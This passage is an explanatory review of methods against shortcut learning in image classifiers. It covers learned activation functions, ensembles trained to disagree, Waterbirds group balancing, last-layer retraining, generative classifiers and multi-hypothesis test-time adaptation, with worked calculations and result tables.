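One experiment on shortcuts joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, as Shah and colleagues had done, but used all ten classes of each. Both halves predicted the label in the training images. In one test set only the digit predicted it, and in the other only the photograph did. A small ReLU network relied entirely on the digits, and when only the photograph predicted the label, it scored no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

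The researchers ran the search once with validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, and once with images in which only the digit did. The training images were ambiguous both times. Each search found an activation function that made new networks rely more on the half that predicted the label in the validation images. The effect was slightly clearer when they also limited how much each layer could amplify its input.

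This is good evidence that a network's design affects which cue it uses. It is weaker evidence that simplicity is the reason, because the search rewarded use of the photograph, not complexity. According to the paper, simplicity is only one aspect of the inductive bias the method changes. The earlier experiment with digits and bands of colour isolates simplicity better, because its scaling factor controlled complexity directly.

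The effect also faded with enough training, and the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits. Even at their best, they were less accurate on the photographs than a network trained on images in which only the photograph predicted the label. A developer could stop training before the networks return to the digits, but would need images in which the digit and the photograph indicate different labels to know when to stop. The return to the digits resembles a result that Morwani and colleagues proved for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in which training approaches a solution that uses only the simple feature.

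### Tasks on which less simplicity bias helped or hurt

Networks with the learned activation functions were barely more accurate than networks with ReLU on ordinary classification of four image datasets. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU that is already widely used.

The results changed when Teney and colleagues had networks output the class as a number on a single scale, instead of choosing among ten options. This makes the function they have to learn more irregular, because classes with neighbouring numbers don't necessarily look alike. The table gives the accuracy of fully connected networks on this version of the task. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing.

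| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7% | 73.9% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| Learned on the same collection | 79.7% | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.6% |
| Learned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6% | 74.5% | 41.0% | 22.6% |

The function learned on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy there but lowered it by 19 points on MNIST, so a bias that suits one dataset can reduce accuracy on another.

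The researchers measured a network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples. More complex networks were more accurate on the number task, but not on ordinary classification. Across 16 sets of tabular data, such as records of electricity prices, simple functions worked better on some, while others needed sharp changes that ReLU networks rarely produce. On modular addition, where a network adds two numbers and reports a remainder, networks with learned activation functions reached high test accuracy about ten times sooner. Some of these networks lost accuracy with longer training, whereas ReLU networks that had learned the rule stayed accurate.

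For images, the bias that makes a network ignore half of a joined picture also gives close to the best available scores on ordinary tests. A developer who chose an activation function by those scores would end up with something like ReLU and get no warning of the shortcut. But these experiments used small, fully connected networks, and the search takes too much computation to repeat easily on large ones.

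### Training several models to disagree

Another approach is to train a set of networks that must solve the same task in different ways. Ordinary ensembles may not do this, because Shah and colleagues found that neither ensembles nor adversarial training reliably overcame the bias. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) therefore penalised networks whose input gradients were aligned. An input gradient measures, for each part of the input, how much a network's score would change if that part changed slightly.

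Suppose the networks receive an image as two numbers, d for the evidence from the digit and v for the evidence from the vehicle. If two networks both calculate 2d, each has the input gradient (2, 0), and the dot product of the gradients is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. If one of them calculates 2v instead, its gradient is (0, 2) and the dot product is 0. Both pairs label the training images equally well, so their classification loss is the same, but the penalty is lower for the pair that uses different cues.

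*Evading the Simplicity Bias* reports that its method reduced the simplicity bias and improved accuracy on out-of-distribution data. According to its supplement, the networks were small classifiers on top of features from a pretrained ResNet. The method could therefore find new uses for those features but could not recover information that the ResNet had discarded.

The developer then has to choose one of the networks, but cannot do so from their training scores. The labels could be meant to name either the vehicle or the digit, and the other feature would then be the shortcut. The training images are identical in both cases. *Diversity through Disagreement for Better Transferability* also points out that training data alone cannot always show whether a feature will work on other data.

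A little extra information can be enough to choose between the networks. In the simplest case, the developer could label ten pictures in which a 0 appears beside a truck. The network that uses the vehicle would call them all trucks, and the one that uses the digit would call none of them trucks. Collecting ten such pictures takes much less work than relabelling a training set, but the developer must find images on which the networks disagree and know their correct labels.

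### Waterbirds and group balance

Many methods receive information about the shortcut during training. Researchers often compare them on Waterbirds, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. A network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the number of training images in each group:

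| Bird | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 images, so a classifier that used only the background would classify 95% of them correctly. Because overall accuracy can hide this reliance on the background, researchers report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, which would be 0% for this classifier.

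The most direct remedy is to balance the groups. A developer could keep 56 images from each, but that leaves only 224 for training. Or they could keep every image and give the rare ones more weight. A waterbird on land would then count 62.5 times as much as a landbird on land (3,498 ÷ 56). But a large network may memorise those 56 images, and then the extra weight teaches it little about waterbirds in general. The well-known method Group DRO adjusts the group weights during training to favour the groups with the highest loss, but it needs a group label for every training image.

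These methods also need some training examples from every group. *Automated Background Swapping* includes a harder test in which the training set contains no landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land. Weighting cannot make up for these missing groups, but putting birds on new backgrounds can, provided that the developer already suspects that the model relies on the background.

Balancing changes how well the background predicts the label but not how available the background is, unlike Hermann and colleagues' changes to the backgrounds in this dataset. The success of balancing is therefore not evidence that simplicity caused the shortcut.

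### Retraining only the last layer

Last-layer retraining is a way to use group labels that takes less computation. A developer trains the whole network as usual, then discards its last layer, freezes the rest and fits a new last layer to images held back from the first stage. The original version, deep feature reweighting, uses equal numbers of these images from each group. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version still performs best among such methods.

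The new layer can only form a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers already compute. If worst-group accuracy rises, those layers must have represented the bird in a usable form, and the old last layer must have relied too heavily on the background. A network can therefore represent a core feature but underuse it. This agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's results, and the same caution applies because these image networks were also pretrained on ImageNet.

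Last-layer retraining had also helped when researchers held out images from the training set without balancing the groups, which was hard to explain. Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse, in which a network's internal representations of all the training images in a class converge on a single average. The larger groups would dominate that average, and held-out images might escape the effect. But neural collapse did not seem to occur within the usual training time on any of four datasets.

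Retraining on the held-out set helped because of the set's group balance. Worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, but retraining brought no improvement over ordinary training when the balance was the same. The methods that had seemed to work without balanced groups were balancing them indirectly.

One of these methods balances only the classes, so it needs no background labels. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so giving the classes equal weight means counting each waterbird about 3.3 times. The rarest group, the 56 waterbirds on land, then counts as 185 images, and its share of the total rises from 1.2% to 2.5%.

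Another method, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to held-out images on which the first network did badly. If that network gave the correct class a probability p, the weight is proportional to

β × exp(−γp),

where β corrects for the size of the class and γ is a setting that the developer chooses. Take the earlier example of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, and suppose the first network uses only the background. It gives the correct animal a probability of 95% in 950 photographs and 5% in the other 50. With γ = 3.3, each of the 50 exceptions weighs exp(3.3 × 0.9), or about 19.5 times, as much as one of the others. Together the exceptions then count for about as much as the other 950 photographs, and the background no longer helps the new layer.

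The first network does badly both on exceptions to the shortcut and on photographs with the wrong label, so the method cannot distinguish between them. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains incorrect labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses the two problems together. It still sorts the methods it compares by whether they need group labels for the training images, the validation images or both.

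### Changing the images

The best-known attempt to make networks use shape is to train them on restyled photographs, in which the original texture no longer predicts the class. This partly worked. Malhotra and colleagues' network used shape more but still favoured other cues when they were more predictive, and Wang and colleagues' network used a shortcut based on shape information. The training changed which cues were useful but did not remove the tendency to take shortcuts.

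Other researchers degrade the training images, for example by blurring them. The programme for the May 2026 meeting of the Vision Sciences Society, *Object Recognition* (2026), lists a poster by Connor Parde on degradation training, which according to the poster's title "helps align CNNs with humans". Another poster covers the "developmental visual diet", which imitates how children's vision matures. The 2025 paper of that name reports that this diet makes networks' vision more shape-based. Neither similarity to humans nor use of shape directly measures reliance on shortcuts, and a network trained on blurred X-rays could still recognise the hospital they came from.

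Some groups train on human judgements as well as labels. In 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a network to imitate people's judgements of which objects are similar, then used it to adjust other pretrained networks. The adjusted networks' measures of similarity matched people's judgements more closely, and the networks were more accurate on out-of-distribution images. Accuracy may have improved because the networks relied less on shortcuts, or because similarity judgements carry information about objects that class labels leave out. Tests with planted cues before and after the adjustment would help distinguish these explanations.

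### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given an image, while a generative classifier learns the probability of the image given each label and picks the label that makes the image most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) argues that generative classifiers must therefore model all the features, both core and spurious, whereas ordinary classifiers can rely mainly on spurious ones.

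A generative classifier could help with a picture of a cow standing on sand. In the earlier example, sand appears behind 95% of camels and 5% of cows, so it is 19 times as common behind camels. Suppose a cow's outline is 99 times as likely in a picture labelled "cow" as in one labelled "camel". If outline and background are independent within each class, and the classes are equally common, the odds in favour of "cow" are 99 ÷ 19, or about 5.2 to 1. The generative classifier therefore gives "cow" a probability of 84%, while a classifier that had learned only the background would give it 5%.

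An ordinary classifier could reach the same answer if it had learned both the outline and the background, but gradient starvation may keep it from learning the outline. A generative model still has to account for the outline, no matter how well it has learned the background.

The paper reports the best results so far on five image and text benchmarks that test models under changed conditions, and less influence from spurious correlations in medical and satellite data. The developer does not need to know the shortcut in advance. Changing the objective seems to reduce shortcut reliance itself, which fits the idea that ordinary training stops too soon. The experiment does not isolate the effect of simplicity, because a generative model differs from an ordinary classifier in many other ways.

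The calculation also shows that the method should fail if no cow in the training set stood on sand. The model might then assign almost no probability to sand behind a cow, and the background could outweigh any evidence from the outline. Generative classifiers therefore still need some exceptions in the training data, or something else that keeps the probability of exceptions from being too low.

### Keeping several hypotheses at test time

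The methods so far are applied before a network is used in new conditions. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using the new images, without labels. A common version changes the settings of the network's normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals, to minimise the entropy of its predictions. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one class has all the probability.

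A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is correct. With two classes, a prediction of "cow" at 95% has the same entropy as a prediction of "camel" at 95%. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an existing adaptation method, DeYO, five times on blurred ImageNet photographs with different random seeds. The final entropies were all between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%, and the run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy.

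Their method keeps three copies of the normalisation settings, adapts each one and averages the predictions. The rest of the network is shared and stays fixed. To keep the copies different, the researchers tried several penalties, including one on aligned input gradients, as in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*.

| Test images | DeYO, one copy | Three copies, no penalty | Three copies, gradient penalty |
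|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs, vision transformer | 60.6% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| Coloured MNIST digits | 76.9% | 79.2% | 81.3% |
| Waterbirds | 86.5% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

Using three copies without any penalty produced about half of each improvement. The penalty added between 0.9 and 2.1 points. Using more than three copies helped little more, and three already roughly triple the computation needed for each prediction.

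The Waterbirds figures are averages over all the test images, not worst-group accuracies, so accuracy could still be poor for one combination of bird and background. Shamsi and colleagues present the penalty as a way to mitigate simplicity bias, but higher average accuracy does not show that the copies used different cues. Averaging the copies' predictions also doesn't select the best copy. If two copies follow the background and give "cow" a probability of 5%, while a third follows the outline and gives it 95%, the average is 35% and the answer is "camel". Having several hypotheses helps only if the better ones are in the majority or are more confident, or if someone has information that identifies them.

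### Replacing one shortcut with another

Removing a shortcut does not necessarily make a network learn the core feature. Suppose the photographs of cows and camels also carry a photographer's stamp that matches the animal 90% of the time, whatever the background. The animal's outline always identifies it but is harder to extract, so a network that can no longer use the background may learn the stamp instead of the outline.

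Once a network has learned the background, the 950 typical photographs have a weight of 0.05 each and the 50 exceptions 0.95, as in the earlier calculation of gradient starvation. The stamp matches the animal in 855 of the typical photographs and misleads in 95. Among the exceptions, it matches in 45 and misleads in 5. The net signal for learning the stamp is therefore

0.05 × (855 − 95) + 0.95 × (45 − 5) = 76.

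If the developer randomises the backgrounds and trains a new network, every photograph starts with a weight of 0.5. The signal for the stamp is then 0.5 × (900 − 100) = 400, more than five times its previous value. The signal for the outline grows by the same factor, from 95 to 500. Since the stamp is easier to extract, the network may well learn it first. Learning the stamp can then reduce the signal for the outline, as learning the background did before.

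Scimeca and colleagues observed this kind of substitution when their networks switched from relying on colour to relying on scale. The learned activation functions similarly steered networks towards one half of the joined images or the other, but did not end shortcut learning.

Group labels cover only the cues that somebody has thought to label, so they do not solve this problem. If the developer balances the photographs by background, the stamp still matches the animal 90% of the time in every group. Worst-group accuracy will not reveal whether the model relies on the stamp, because the groups are not defined by it. Labelling more cues soon becomes impractical. With two classes and ten cues that are each present or absent, there are 2 × 2^10 = 2,048 groups, and the Waterbirds training set would average just over two images per group.

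Methods that learn from a network's own errors can respond to a shortcut that nobody has identified, but only if the data contain exceptions to it. In the first COVID-19 dataset, the source of an X-ray always predicted the label, so a network that used the source would make no errors to learn from. Networks trained to disagree do not need exceptions in the training set. A developer can run these networks on new, unlabelled images and ask a person to label the ones on which they disagree.
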